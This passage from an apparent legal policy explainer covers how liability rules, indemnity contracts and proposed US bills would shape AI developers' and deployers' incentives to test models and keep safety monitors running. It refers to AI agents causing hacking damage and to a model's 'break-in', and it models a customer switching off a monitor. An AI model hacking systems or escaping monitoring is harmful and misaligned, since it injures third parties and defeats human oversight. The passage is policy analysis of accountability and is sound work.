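The choice of rule also affects whether anybody keeps the monitor running. Suppose the accident has a 2% yearly chance while the monitor is off and none while it is on. Keeping it on prevents $1 million of expected harm a year but costs the bookkeeping company $150,000 in delays. Because the company has only $5 million to lose, the monitor saves it just $100,000 a year in expected damages, so the company switches the monitor off.

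The developer could make the safeguard impossible to switch off, which would cost it $700,000 a year in lost sales. Under several liability, the change would save the developer only $600,000 in damages, so it would not make it. Under joint and several liability, the change would save $900,000, so the developer would make it. This is the best reason to hold a developer responsible for the share of damages that a customer can't pay. But the developer might instead refuse to sell to small customers, as DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling to makers of medical implants.

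### Contracts that move the loss

If the bookkeeping company had $100 million in assets and had agreed to indemnify the developer, it would face the whole $1 million of expected harm and keep the monitor on. Shifting the loss by contract can work well when the customer controls the cheapest precaution and can pay for the harm. But the developer would then save nothing by finding the fault in its model, and the customer may be unable to see or repair that fault.

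Many customers also have little power to negotiate. One large AI provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to lawyers at Dickinson Wright. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, has published a model state law that would void business contracts shifting a frontier developer's liability to others. The Institute for Law & AI more cautiously recommends that Congress adopt joint and several liability and consider some limits on indemnities for powerful developers.

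A complete ban would also prevent the useful contract in the example. A legislature could instead let customers take over liability for precautions they control, such as leaving the monitor on, but not for faults in training or tests the developer failed to run. Audit records would show which failure had occurred.

### The federal drafts

Senators Dick Durbin (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn (Republican) released the Trump America AI Act as a discussion draft on 18 March 2026. The table compares the main terms of these two proposals with those of the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill. Its descriptions of the Senate proposals come from Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* and Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To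 AI Liability* (2026).

| | AI LEAD Act | Blackburn's draft | Future of Life Institute's model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims against developers | Defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty, strict liability | Negligence, strict liability, warranty | State product liability law, with the developer as manufacturer |
| Help with proof | Courts could infer a defect from circumstantial evidence | No need to prove a safer design if the actual one was "manifestly unreasonable" | Lists factors that make a model defective, such as its human control mechanisms |
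| When deployers are liable | If they substantially modify the system without permission or intentionally misuse it | As developers, if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it | In proportion to their contribution to the harm |
| Sharing the loss | A deployer could ask to leave the case if the developer is solvent and within the court's reach | Joint and several if both contributed | Joint and several liability possible |
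| Contracts | Voids user terms that waive rights or unreasonably restrict liability | Similar | Voids business contracts that offload the developer's liability |

The $50 million case would test the AI LEAD Act's rule on deployers. If the developer provided an off switch for the monitor, the bookkeeping company could argue that using it was neither an unauthorised modification nor misuse. The company could then ask to be dismissed from the case, unless the court found independent grounds to hold it liable. That might leave the developer as the only defendant and weaken the company's incentive to use the monitor. Blackburn's draft would keep both companies responsible if the court found that both contributed to the harm.

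The AI LEAD Act would also apply to suits over harm that occurred before Congress passed it. This could compensate existing victims, but it cannot change how careful anyone was at the time.

Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act, published as a draft on 7 October 2026, would go further and hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Claimants would no longer need the test logs to prove carelessness, and good logs would no longer be a complete defence for the developer. The logs would still help establish what caused the harm and how to divide the damages.

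Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy propose separate duties for developers and deployers in their AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to adopt reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Under the "reason to know" standard, a developer would gain less from avoiding tests, because it could not rely entirely on ignorance.

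None of these drafts is law. Blackburn's would expand liability and also require federal evaluations of advanced systems, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that do not take part. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says Democrats are preparing legislation for the next Congress on both independent testing and company liability.

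### A malfunction doctrine in negligence

Courts could also help claimants without waiting for Congress. In product liability cases, American courts already let a jury infer a defect when a product fails in a way that normally happens only if it is defective. For example, if a new car's steering wheel comes off on a straight road, the driver does not have to identify which part was defective.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar rule for negligence. If a model acts much like a person committing a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly performs less safely than people may legitimately expect, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The payments company could rely on the break-in itself. Unlike under strict liability, the developer could still argue to the jury that it had taken reasonable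 care.

Ramakrishnan would also widen the duty of care to cover economic or emotional injury when a model's conduct closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Choi notes that courts often dismiss claims for purely economic loss, partly because such claims could be almost unlimited. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, a business that lost nine days of trade would have a better claim even if the agent had not damaged its servers.

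Ramakrishnan prefers this to replacing negligence with strict or product liability. He thinks negligence can better account for the many benefits a useful model brings to people other than its developer. Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm but captures only part of the gain. Negligence is also broader than product liability, which may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

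Under ordinary negligence, a developer with no records may win because the claimant cannot prove what went wrong. Under a malfunction doctrine, the claimant could reach a jury without those records, and the developer would need them to show that it tested the model and took the results seriously. This would give the developer a reason to write more down, though not to record a warning that it intends to ignore. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough and wants regulation as well.

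The doctrine is weak because it infers carelessness from bad behaviour. Steering wheels rarely come off carefully built cars, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a carefully built frontier model will not misbehave. A careful developer might therefore face a jury almost as often as a careless one, and juries might decide similar cases differently. The Future of Life Institute considers it impossible for plaintiffs to prove negligence or a defect when a few laboratories hold the evidence, and has drafted a separate strict liability bill for catastrophic harm. Its argument is strongest where developers keep no reliable records, a problem that mandatory logs could partly fix.

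The inference also doesn't show which company was at fault. In the $50 million case, the break-in could have happened because the developer trained the model badly, because the bookkeeping company removed a safeguard, or both. A court could let the case proceed against every company that controlled a relevant practice, then require each to produce its own logs. The developer would have a reason to prove that the monitor was off, and the bookkeeping company to prove that the developer's tests had missed the fault.
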